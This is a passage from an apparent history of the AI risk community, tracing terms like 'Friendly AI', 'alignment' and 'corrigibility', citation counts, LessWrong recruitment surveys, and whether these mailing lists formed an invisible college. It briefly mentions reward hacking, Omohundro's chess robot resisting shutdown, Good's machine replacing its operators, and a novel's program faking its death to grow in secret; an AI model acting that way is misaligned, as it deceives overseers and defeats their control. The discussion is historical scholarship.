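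The name came to cover more claims as people used it. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which parts of the case for AI risk he rejected, Yudkowsky's version of the thesis included the claims that AIs are not automatically nice and that "moral internalism" is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act to be right must have some motive to do it. Caplan replied on Econlib that he agreed AIs were not automatically nice, but found the rest too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. He assumed the statements were all roughly synonymous, but someone could reject moral internalism and still think that AIs would turn out nice because people would train them well.

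Yudkowsky's word "supergoal" did less well, even though it reached an academic paper. Bostrom used it twice in 2003, once to describe a machine whose supergoal was to serve humanity and once to warn against failing to give a machine "the supergoal of philanthropy". By 2012 he was writing "final goals", the philosophers' usual term, and LessWrong's wiki was using "terminal value". Anyone who knew either term had no need for "supergoal". "Existential risk" and "corrigibility" survived more easily because no common word existed for what they described.

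### From friendliness to alignment

Around 2014 and 2015, people in the network largely replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "alignment". Russell was using "value alignment" for the problem of giving machines the right objectives, and MIRI titled its late 2014 research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Andrus and colleagues describe value alignment as the question of whether an AI's programmed objective matches "those of relevant humans or humanity as a whole". Nobody recorded a single decision to change terms, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

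The word "friendly" encouraged people to imagine a machine with a pleasant manner or human feelings. Bostrom warned in 2003 that treating superintelligence as if it were human led to many misconceptions. But in the same paper, he explained why a friendly machine would stay friendly by comparing it to a true friend, who would not want to become someone who hurt you. The argument works without this comparison. A machine that wants X will usually avoid changing itself to want Y, because that would make X less likely.

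"Friendly AI" was also closely associated with Yudkowsky and his treatise. A computer scientist who used the term in a grant application would have seemed to endorse his designs and his expectation of a sudden leap, whereas "value alignment" had the support of a textbook author. "Alignment" probably also benefited from describing a matter of degree. Researchers could ask whether one existing program was better aligned than another, but no Friendly AI in the treatise's sense existed.

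The new term soon covered much more than the old one had. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) includes "tool alignment", which is about programs that do not act as agents, such as image classifiers. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long academic survey, has chapters on learning from human feedback and on safety evaluations. This breadth helped bring in researchers who had no interest in superintelligence, but it also makes a rise in the number of papers on "alignment" poor evidence that more people were working on Yudkowsky's problem.

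Roytburg and Miller describe another way ideas travelled without their original names. In their view, the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned earlier philosophical worries into a technical agenda. They relate its "negative side effects" to the paperclip problem and its "reward hacking" to Yudkowsky's scenarios. In reward hacking, a machine gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer could work on side effects or reward hacking without having read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

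### What the counts measure

The best-known attempt to measure this literature is by Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*. They collected writing on alignment from many sources and analysed the two largest that did not duplicate each other: 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. An algorithm grouped the texts by similarity, without preset categories, and found five clusters, on agents, tools, theoretical foundations, governance and human values. Theory was more common on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

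Kirchner and his colleagues counted three times as many posts as papers, but a post can be a few paragraphs long and a paper can report a year's work. They were surprised to find that the number of arXiv papers had recently fallen. According to the forum version of their study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the fall was not real, and they corrected the published dataset. Their counts do not show how often papers cited posts.

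In a survey from the same year, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*. The post's author worried that researchers in such a small field, with much of its publishing and reviewing in one place, might come to think alike.

Nobody appears to have counted how often papers from 2025 and 2026 cite forum posts, but there are examples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a "shortform" entry (a note too brief to be a full post) from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It also cites several items from the AI company Anthropic's research blog, one from Redwood Research's blog, a personal newsletter and an essay on a philosopher's own website. The forum is now one of several informal sources that authors cite. Researchers were citing unrefereed reports long before blogs existed,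 and the paper's references also include a RAND Corporation memorandum from 1962.

Anyone who relies on citation counts will miss much of the forum's influence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) used an academic search engine to collect papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four starting papers on value alignment. The researchers ranked the 576 results by citations, read down the ranking, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. This is a sensible method when reading time is short. But a forum post could enter the sample only if the search engine had indexed it as a paper that cited one of the four, and without academic citations it would have ranked near the bottom.

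Authors themselves also direct citations away from the forum. In the forum version of their study, Kirchner and his colleagues ask people who use the dataset to cite the manuscript. If ten researchers learn of the study from the forum post, and eight cite the manuscript while two cite nothing, the post gets no citations even though all ten read it. Yudkowsky's institute did something similar in 2013 when it reissued the 2008 debate about foom as a book with citations added. The book is easier to cite than 55 blog posts, but anyone counting citations by date would place the argument five years too late.

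Citation counts can also exaggerate how far a term has spread. If a hundred papers use "corrigibility" but most of their authors work with one another, the term has spread mostly within the network. Roytburg and Miller's study gives some reason to suspect this. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, with keyword lists and then a language model, and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers. The study left out preprints and forum posts, so it probably missed many of the people who used the network's vocabulary most.

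### Would academics have coined the terms anyway?

A sceptic could say that the lists contributed little, because the ideas were fairly obvious and academics would soon have found their own words for them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments compiled by Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's director, contains plenty of evidence for this view. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that it would be important to give very intelligent machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained that people could not count on switching such a machine off, because it could recommend who its operators should be, suggest paying them well, and eventually replace them with robots. The hero of Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* is a program that improves itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

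The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued in 1974 that people could make robots perfectly safe only if they knew exactly what they would want in every future situation. Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty with Bostrom in 1998.

When Wei Dai questioned whether this history was worth the effort, lukeprog answered that it could reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. But the timeline probably makes the early writers seem closer to later ones than they were. A concept is easier to find in an old novel once someone has named it, and the timeline's headings use later phrases, such as "convergent instrumental goals" for what the program in Ryan's novel does.

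Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, looks like a better test because he was a computer scientist with his own research career. He argued that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goal unchanged. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while off. He reasoned from the economic theory of rational choice and used his own word, "drives".

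The test is imperfect because Omohundro knew people in the network. He thanked Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and Ben Goertzel, among others, for discussing the ideas with him, and he presented the paper at a conference that Goertzel had helped to organise. His paper shows that a scientist could derive the argument from standard theory and name it without borrowing the lists' vocabulary, but it can't show that he would have written it if nobody had been discussing such machines.

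Omohundro's term "drive" did not become the usual one either. In 2012 Bostrom restated much of the argument as the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Bostrom's term is less vivid but more accurate, because "drive" suggests an urge, whereas Omohundro's chess robot protects itself only to win games.

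The sceptic is therefore probably right about most of the ideas, though the words might well have been different. It is much less clear that academics would have taken up the subject as early without the lists and blogs. Good raised the problem in 1970, proposed an association to study it and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980, but SIAI did not open until 2000.

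## How readers became members, donors and researchers

Many of the people who carried these terms into research institutes had begun as readers, but very few readers went that far. In a 2024 appeal for donations, Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, estimated that about 3 million people read the site each year and guessed that between 3,000 and 30,000 of them, or 0.1% to 1%, were active users. People who went further usually read for a long time, began to comment and met other readers in person. Some later gave money, volunteered or took a job.

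### From first visit to regular contributor

People found LessWrong through links, search engines and friends, and many came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry is raised by a professor and investigates magic by experiment. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* credits the story with introducing many of the site's newcomers after 2010. Lightcone lists it, along with the most popular posts on LessWrong and on Scott Alexander's blog, as people's usual first contact with the site's ideas. The story could reach people who would never have searched for anything about superintelligent machines, and its readers did not need the composure about the future that SL4 expected of its subscribers.

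LessWrong users have surveyed each other since 2009. The page *2022 Survey Results* lists the number of respondents to each survey, and *2023 survey results* (2024) adds another year.

| Year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | 1,090 |
| 2012 | 1,195 |
| 2013 | 1,636 |
| 2014 | 1,503 |
| 2016 | 3,083 |
| 2017 | About 300 |
| 2020 | 61 |
| 2022 | 186 |
| 2023 | 558 |

These numbers depend heavily on publicity, so they are a poor guide to how many people were reading. The 2016 survey drew the most respondents even though LessWrong was in decline, probably because many of them came from the various blogs its readers had moved to. In 2023 the organiser advertised the survey in one place after another and tracked how many responses each brought in.

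The surveys give a rough idea of how many readers became writers. In 2011, 519 of the 1,090 respondents reported a karma score other than zero and 406 skipped the question, so at least 48 per cent had posted or commented. The share among all readers must have been far lower, since people who fill in a long questionnaire about a website tend to be its keenest users. Turnover was also high. Of the roughly 1,200 people who responded in 2012, about 500 had taken the previous year's survey and about 300 were new to the site.

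Most of these readers did not put AI first. Asked about near-term threats to humanity in the 2012 survey, almost a third of respondents chose a pandemic, nearly twice as many as chose the next most popular answer, so no more than about one in six can have chosen AI. LessWrong had far more readers than there were people who wanted to work on AI risk, and those people had to come from a minority of its readership.

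Lightcone estimates that new readers who become active intellectual contributors usually take three or four years to do so, with a lot of in-person contact and talking to friends. Lightcone was raising money for a conference venue when it wrote this, so it had a reason to stress meeting in person. But its estimate fits what people say about their own careers.

Some commenters who had started by replying to someone else's posts went on to form research groups and do original work. According to Luke Muehlhauser's history of early work on AI risk, LessWrong discussions of decision theory, the study of how to make choices, led to a workshop and then to a specialised mailing list. He called the list home to some of the most advanced work in the field, and was told off in the comments for boasting. Readers also pointed out that the discussions had done little for Yudkowsky's own theory and had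 instead produced many variants of a different one, updateless decision theory.

Readers also became donors. RationalWiki describes LessWrong as a key place for SIAI to raise money and recruit staff. After two of Lightcone's three largest funders dropped out, it asked the site's users for money, and its 2024 appeal raised at least $1.6 million. Some donors gave far more than others. In 2023, two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs gave Lightcone $1 million each, while Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

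### Three careers and a departure

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, wrote to SL4 in the 2000s. He took a doctorate in Switzerland on the theory of extremely intelligent machines, and in 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. His interest in AI did not come from SL4, since he had already worked at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's company. His career also shows that not every successful subscriber was a recruit to AI safety, since DeepMind's founders took the risks seriously but set out to build general AI.

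Ryan Kidd's route was much longer. He read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story in high school but did not expect human-level AI soon. He came back to the idea around 2020 through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can. While taking a physics doctorate in Queensland, he helped run a student group, and his main concern moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI. He took an online course, applied unsuccessfully to FHI and another institute, and joined the pilot of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He then sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, which got him invited onto the team. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

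Asya Bergal, who makes grants at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, tells Kidd's story in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). She used an AI model to summarise what he and others had told her, then lightly edited the summaries. She chose people whose work she thought important, so their stories show how someone can enter the field but not how people typically do.

In 2018 an independent writer named Alex Zhu posted answers to common questions about Paul Christiano's research plans. Evan Hubinger, who later helped to introduce the term "mesa-optimisation", said the post helped him understand the plans as a whole for the first time and was a major factor in his coming to work on them. In the research areas Crane studied, a newcomer would more often have learned this from a supervisor than from another reader's public explanation.

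The writer Andrew Hickey left LessWrong after reading it quietly for quite a while. At first he found the people interesting and their beliefs a bit odd. Then he noticed a number of self-described pick-up artists and a racist who kept bringing up IQ. He concluded that "this place needs to be burned down and the earth salted", and later wrote a satirical murder mystery set among transhumanists. He left because of the people there, and said little in his account about whether he found the arguments for AI risk convincing.

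RationalWiki also describes an unnamed believer who became a critic after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. It claims that LessWrong members then harassed him around the internet, but its editors have marked the claim as lacking a citation.

### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who were working, or likely to work, on risks to humanity's long-term future. It asked advisers in several fields to recommend people with especially valuable careers ahead of them who had come to notice since about mid-2017. It invited 242 people, offered each $200, and received 217 replies. The questionnaire probably took about three hours.

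Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who designed the survey, first asked respondents an open question: what, since their early teens, had increased the good they could expect to do beyond what was normal for people of similar ability and background? Respondents then chose the four most important items from their lists. Their answers included blogs and "my mom".

Next, respondents rated 34 named organisations, written works and meeting places. An item earned 1 point for each person it had slightly helped, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot, according to Open Philanthropy. It lost 1, 3 or 10 points for each person it had hindered, depending on how much. Finally, respondents named the three influences that had helped them most.

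In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose lists Yudkowsky's writing among the influences that did well on several measures, along with the writing of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, FHI, student and local groups, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. LessWrong was in a second tier because its position varied with the measure. The survey listed LessWrong before and after its 2017 relaunch as separate items, and asked respondents to exclude Yudkowsky's essays from both. No item received more than 10 per cent of the points. Among the listed items, organisations accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the credited influence, and all written works for 20 to 30 per cent.

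Specific people also mattered. When Rose used answers to the open question to include conversations and other direct contact, individuals received about 30 per cent of the credit and written works about 15 per cent.

Open Philanthropy found that another person had played some part in introducing respondents to these ideas in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36 per cent. Respondents rarely named the same person, and nobody had introduced more than two of them. The median respondent was 20 when they first encountered the ideas. A somewhat higher share of these respondents had arrived through LessWrong or the Harry Potter story than in a much larger survey of effective altruists that year.

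The median year of first contact was 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences took effect between 2015 and 2018. The survey is therefore much better evidence about the later LessWrong than about its founding years, and it can't show how people came to join Extropians or SL4.

Lightcone quotes a more flattering result from the same survey. LessWrong's operators had spent about $46 for each point it earned, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. The points were weighted by how valuable Open Philanthropy's advisers thought each respondent's career was, so the ranking depends partly on the advisers' opinions.

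### What changed when people saw a list

The most recent large set of figures Bergal reported in 2026 comes from a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. Respondents named their four most important influences without prompting, and in another part of the survey chose four from a long list. Bergal gives the unprompted counts, and Lightcone gives the prompted counts, which the funder had rounded to the nearest five.

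| Influence | Named without prompting | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky's writing | 12 | 40 |

LessWrong was a leading influence on 4 per cent of respondents when they answered unprompted and 12 per cent when they were shown a list. The list barely raised the figure for Yudkowsky's writing, perhaps because people remember an author more easily than the website where they read him. It more than quadrupled the count for Open Philanthropy, which was running the survey and funding much of the field. Similarly, in 2020 Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the prompted measures but 13th or 15th on the others. Some people probably named it out of politeness or gratitude. But a list can also remind people of real influences they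 had forgotten, so LessWrong's true share may lie between the two figures.

People inside the community can give much higher estimates. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered alignment research in the year from April 2022 had done so mainly because of one very gloomy LessWrong post by Yudkowsky. He based this on occasional conversations, presumably not with a representative sample of new researchers.

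By 2026 courses and fellowships had become a major way into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It also reports that more than 7,000 people have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, an organisation founded in 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of a job in the field, since otherwise BlueDot would have taught a surprisingly large share of the people in it.

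### Why credit is not cause

80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each person about 10 per cent more likely to join the field. In that case, about 909 of the 1,000 who joined would have done so anyway, and the courses added 91. The list of successful former students would look the same if the true figure were 2 per cent, but the courses would then have added only about 20 people.

The same problem affects anyone who credits LessWrong. Suppose 10,000 people read Yudkowsky's essays, 20 of them later work on AI risk, and all 20 name the essays as a major influence. Perhaps 15 would otherwise have come to the subject through Bostrom's book or a student group, so the essays added five researchers. If the essays also put off ten people who would have joined by another route, the field ended up with five fewer researchers overall. A survey of the 20 could not distinguish these cases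 because of survivorship bias, since it would leave out the ten who were put off. Rose acknowledged this, describing the data as primarily "about success stories".

Answers from respondents who were partly put off suggest that the problem is real. These respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for items connected with LessWrong's rationalist community than for other items, even where the overall effect was strongly positive.

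Self-selection can make a site seem to have produced the interests that brought people to it. One of Bergal's interviewees, Max, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for the process to go well. He did not know that anyone was working on it. If someone like Max later finds LessWrong and takes a job in the field, his earlier interest explains much of both. The site may still have mattered if he learned there that such jobs existed or met people who could offer him one.

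Memory is also unreliable. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20 per cent had contradicted themselves, naming one organisation, work or meeting place among the four most important influences of their lives, then preferring a different one when they saw the list. This makes small differences between the scores hard to trust.

### Who was missing

Of the 1,090 people who answered LessWrong's 2011 survey, 972 (89 per cent) were men and 92 (8 per cent) were women. Lightcone describes the site's audience as mostly American and English-speaking. RationalWiki calls its membership narrow and WEIRD, psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Student groups later gave people more ways to join, but mainly at famous universities. In a 2020 survey, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the influence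 that respondents credited to effective altruist groups.

One explanation for LessWrong's narrow membership is that most of its first users came from Overcoming Bias and the transhumanist lists, and people who join through links and friends tend to resemble existing members. This would keep the membership narrow even if nobody meant to exclude anyone.

RationalWiki puts more blame on the culture. It criticizes the site's insular jargon and a rule against discussing politics that left Silicon Valley libertarianism as the unspoken default. It also says that discussions of the supposed merits of racism encouraged people on the far right to stay. Hickey's reasons for leaving support part of this, though he is only one reader and a man. The site's surveys could count only the women who were there in 2011, so they missed those who had looked around and left.

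Recent recruitment shows the professional gap more clearly. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy, operations and consulting. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The interviewers thought the nature of the subject and jobs explained part of the difficulty. The usual route into the field also suits young people, since a student like Kidd can spend years reading, attending workshops and taking short fellowships before anyone offers a salary.

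## How well the concept fits the AI risk networks

An invisible college consists of people, so a mailing list or website is at most the place where they meet. One subscriber estimated in June 2000 that about 30 of the roughly 800 subscribers to Extropians posted regularly. The rest may have learned a lot from the list, but they contributed little or nothing to it. The seven tests therefore have to apply to the people who wrote in each venue, especially those who wrote about AI.

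### Who wrote the most

*extropians by date* (1999), an index of the Extropians archive, lists the author and subject of each message. A sample of 100 consecutive messages from autumn 1999, roughly two days' traffic, has 29 authors.

| Author | Messages | Messages with AI in the subject line |
|---|---|---|
| Spudboy100 | 15 | 0 |
| Robert Bradbury | 13 | 4 |
| Technotranscendence | 9 | 0 |
| Spike Jones | 8 | 0 |
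| Replicant00 | 8 | 0 |
| The other 24 | 47 | 9 |

The five most active of the 29 authors wrote 53 per cent of the messages. Under Price's square-root rule, about five would have written half, so authorship was about as concentrated here as in the scientific fields Price studied.

However, these five were not a core of people working on AI. Only Bradbury posted under a subject line that mentioned AI. Fourteen of Spudboy100's fifteen messages were in threads that had grown out of an argument about religion. Nine people wrote the thirteen messages on AI, mostly in a thread about how to stop an AI from breaking out of confinement. Yudkowsky wrote only two messages, both on AI, which puts him joint twelfth by total messages but second by messages on AI. The sample is also so small that a single quarrel could determine who ranks first.

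Subscribers knew that frequent posts were not necessarily valuable ones. In March 2000 one complained about a few people who sent thirty or forty messages a day, most of them "personal quipping". He had set up a separate mailbox for the list and emptied it twice a day. The thread's title, "328 subscribers - four who post", also suggests that the estimate of 800 subscribers three months later may be too high. In 2002 Lee Daniel Crocker defended the list's posting limit, arguing that people who post many messages a day often post "fluff". He admitted that counting messages was a poor measure of quality, but thought it was better than none.

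A member's reputation could be far out of proportion to how much they posted. In February 1999 Yudkowsky proposed a filter that would start newcomers with the messages the most prominent Extropians were receiving, and he named Max More, Crocker and Anders Sandberg. Together, the three wrote one of the 100 messages.

An editor's selection is a better guide to influence, though it has its own bias. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects the posts that someone thought worth keeping from two weeks of argument. Hanson wrote four of the fifteen. Finney, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Damien Sullivan wrote two each, and three other people wrote one each. The selection is on Hanson's university web pages, so he probably made it.

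### The tests applied

Only SL4 clearly passes the first test, having a shared problem. Extropians shared an enthusiasm, and the writers on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong shared an interest in how people reason, but AI risk was one subject among several on all three.

The evidence for informal ties is much stronger. Price's scientists sent one another "pre-preprints", and Goertzel did the same on SL4 in *Novamente goal system* (2002). Yudkowsky had asked him to explain the goals of Novamente, the AI system Goertzel was building. Goertzel found this hard to do in isolation, so he posted a section on Friendly AI from a book in progress, warning that he had just typed it. In October 2000 the two men had put off a fuller argument until each could read the other's new documents, one of which was still unpublished. When Hibbard attacked Yudkowsky's draft chapter in June 2006, he copied his message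 to three lists besides SL4, including the successor to Extropians. The ties therefore often connected people across venues as well as within them.

It is harder to say whether work accumulated. In February 2002 Yudkowsky complained that an Extropians discussion of AI had no trace of the concepts in his treatise. He said that nobody was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals, and that people were "asking the same questions they were asking in 1999". Judging progress by whether people had adopted his own ideas was hardly neutral, but his complaint about repetition is believable. Finney's first post in Hanson's selection repeated an article he had sent to the list seven weeks earlier. On LessWrong, by contrast, writers could link to an earlier post and build on it.

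In the table, "not established" marks the cells that only a proper count of authors or replies could settle.

| Test | Extropians | SL4 | Overcoming Bias | LessWrong to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared problem | Not met: 13 of 100 messages were about AI | Met: subscribers started from superhuman AI | Partly met: the shared problem was bias | Partly met: at most one in six survey respondents put AI first among near-term threats |
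| 2. Informal ties | Met: Moravec sent a draft chapter for criticism | Met: Goertzel and Yudkowsky circulated drafts | Partly met: authors answered one another, but less than Hanson had hoped | Met: discussions led to a workshop and a specialised list |
| 3. Productive core | Partly met: five people wrote 53% of a sample, mostly on other subjects | Not established: the same few names recur in the known disputes | Met: four people wrote 75 of 90 early posts, and outsiders applied to Hanson | Not established: Yudkowsky's essays dominated, but who connected the rest is unclear |
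| 4. Recruitment by the core | Partly met: newcomers joined through a program, though some did original work | Partly met: Legg had worked at Goertzel's company, but most people's routes are unknown | Partly met: many readers came, but few became regular authors | Met: Yudkowsky's writing drew in people who later did research |
| 5. Cumulative publication | Not met on AI: old questions kept returning | Partly met: some drafts became chapters, but good messages got buried | Partly met: the foom debate led to a longer report | Met: posts built on earlier ones, most clearly in decision theory |
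| 6. Openness to outsiders | Partly met: members argued freely about AI but refused to debate "the basics" | Partly met: critics stayed for years, but they shared the main premise | Met: economists, philosophers and amateurs disagreed in public | Partly met: GiveWell's critique topped the votes, but less prominent critics felt ignored |
| 7. Growth | Not established: traffic was about the same in 1994 and 2000 | Not established: the list had emptied by 2011 after a rise of unknown size | Not met: the audience grew much faster than the conversation | Partly met: survey responses rose almost tenfold by 2013, but publicity affected them |

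No venue passes every test, but their members overlapped. Five of Overcoming Bias's first contributors had come from Extropians, and Yudkowsky later took much of the blog's readership to LessWrong. Judging each venue alone would make SL4's decline look like the end of a network, when most of its active members had moved elsewhere.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names all 34 people on Hanson's list of invitees, counting Hanson himself. The list includes Bostrom, Finney, McCluskey, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, along with Moravec, Minsky and I. J. Good. Not everyone took part, and some may not have known Hanson. Still, the list shows whom he wanted to consult about a particular problem, which makes it closer to Crane's questionnaire than any count of messages.

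The best candidate for an invisible college is therefore a few dozen people who kept meeting in different venues. Most subscribers and readers were their audience, from which they sometimes recruited. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader claim that the lists themselves were invisible colleges.

### Three objections and two definitions

The strength of the usual objections depends on which definition of an invisible college one accepts. Leah Lievrouw's broad definition requires informal communication among scholars who share an interest or a goal. Alesia Zuccala's narrower one describes scholars who work in a subject specialty, often publish on it, and communicate both formally and informally.

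Most members were not researchers. In 2001 one subscriber described Extropians as essentially a forum for people interested in the progress made by Kurzweil, Minsky, Drexler and others, which sounds more like a supporters' club than a research group. But a group with many marginal members can still contain a college. Most of the rural sociologists in Crane's survey were transients, and she still found a college among the rest. The lists' regular members are harder to count as scholars, since Finney and McCluskey earned their living in other ways and Yudkowsky had no training. Lievrouw's definition includes them if "scholar" means someone who does scholarly work, as Finney and Yudkowsky did when they wrote about the singularity. Zuccala's definition excludes anyone who seldom published on the subject, however good their emails were.

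The fact that the discussions were public also weakens the fit less than it might seem. Price's scientists exchanged letters and drafts among themselves, but he required only that a college be unofficial, not that it be secret. Extropians was also not public at the start. Even in August 1996, when its web archive was a couple of weeks old, More suggested that people could add their own best old messages only if anyone they quoted agreed. SL4 was much more open. By April 2001, one Extropians member was directing another to SL4's web archive for the latest arguments about open-source AI and how SIAI should handle the media.

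Public access changed the conversation on the lists, because people who know that strangers are reading may write for them. It also let in people whom no professor would have put on a mailing list for preprints. But an unrefereed message that its author may withdraw the next day is informal even if anyone can read it, so neither definition excludes the lists for being public.

The lack of refereed papers is the most serious of the three objections. In 1998 Hanson published "Is a singularity just around the corner?" in the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He argued from the supply and demand of investment that the world economy has a slow and a fast mode of growth, and might switch to the fast one in roughly a century and a half. The paper applied economics to a subject the Extropians cared about, but Hanson classes it as non-academic in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

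Members later had more success at academic publishing. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* lists the contents of a special issue that included Hanson and Goertzel alongside the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. Two other contributors, Damien Broderick and Francis Heylighen, had been on Hanson's list of invitees. Several of the papers responded to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers, so the issue is better evidence that members could write for a journal than that they had built their own literature.

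The best defence of applying the concept here is that refereed papers measure acceptance by a discipline, and these people had no discipline to accept them. Hagstrom had made a similar point about areas without an academic home. Lievrouw's definition allows this defence because it requires communication rather than publication. By this definition, there was probably an invisible college by the late 1990s, when Hanson, Bostrom, Finney and Yudkowsky were arguing about the same machines. Zuccala's definition does not allow the defence, and under it there was hardly a college before Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003, and only a very small one afterwards, made up of the few members who published.

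### A college or a school?

If SL4 was a school in Crane's sense, Yudkowsky was its leader. Anyone who criticised his institute's plans there was arguing with the person who had written the list's main text and could end the thread.

On LessWrong his essays had a similar place. The LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles* lists posts with the concepts they introduced or discussed, and the first nine entries are all his. This exaggerates his share of the thinking, since LessWrong had imported his old posts while Hanson's stayed on Overcoming Bias. But newcomers who learned the vocabulary from the wiki would have learned it mostly from him. When his institute published the foom debate as a book in 2013, the biographical note described him as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI. There were few other candidates, since "Friendly AI" was his own term for a problem he had largely defined.

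In-group vocabulary is weaker evidence of a school, because every specialty has one. The mathematicians Crane studied were just as hard for an outsider to follow. Vocabulary counts towards a school only if members use it to avoid answering people who haven't learned it, and the Extropians did not defer to Yudkowsky's. He complained in 2002 that they ignored his terms altogether. In June of that year Eugen Leitl, a regular on the list, told him that any self-improving AI that took off would be malign by default, and that if Yudkowsky built it, it would be "most assuredly yours". Yudkowsky answered that keeping his personal influence out of the AI was part of the problem to be solved, and that any competent team might produce the same result.

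SL4 had dissenters on central questions too. In May 2002 Goertzel disputed that anyone could reason from first principles about whether an AI's goals would stay the same as it changed itself. He compared such reasoning to the confident arguments about the stability of weather systems that were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. Crane thought colleges needed this kind of borrowing from other fields. Goertzel's objection also challenged the central aim of Yudkowsky's design, which was to keep a machine friendly through any number of revisions.

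Outsiders could also reach the list. In October 2002 a subscriber dismissed a claim attributed to Hibbard's new book as nonsense. Hibbard, who was not subscribed, asked Goertzel to forward a reply agreeing that the claim was nonsense but denying that he had made it. He was still arguing on the list in 2006, and members of a closed school would have had little reason to tolerate him for so long.

Another transhumanist answered a critic in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a post on the critic's blog. He replied to each of the critic's likely reasons for disliking the movement. He agreed that followers of the novelist Ayn Rand were common in transhumanist circles and found them frustrating too. But he was not a libertarian, so he had little interest in objections to worries about AI that were really objections to libertarianism. He also found Bostrom's argument for prioritizing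 existential risk convincing.

Ties to other disciplines were uneven. Hanson sent his invitation to the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and economists and Oxford philosophers later wrote for Overcoming Bias. Hanson was an economist, and Yudkowsky's institute printed his side of the foom debate in full.

The connection with working AI researchers was weaker. When Yudkowsky criticised various approaches to AI on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, a commenter named Harris thought his reactions were fair but out of date. Harris said that researchers had "grown out" of most of these ideas, and that large projects to teach computers common sense had always been marginal. He pointed readers to the papers of a leading machine learning conference, which were free online. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about SIAI's staff in 2012. The isolation was partly mutual,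 since few machine learning researchers took any interest in superintelligence, but the bloggers could still have read the papers.

Extropians was too quarrelsome to be a school, and Overcoming Bias had two leading authors who disagreed. SL4 and early LessWrong are harder to classify. Both relied heavily on one man's texts, but both also kept critics among their members and argued with them at length. On Crane's account, how a group treats critics matters more than what it reads, so "college with a dominant leader" describes them better than "school". The strongest evidence that they were schools is their neglect of current AI research, because a group can debate the critics it has and still miss what people in the neighbouring field are doing.

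### Separation in the later field

Recent studies have found that AI safety researchers work largely apart from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of all collaborations on the two fields' conference papers stayed within one field, compared with 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

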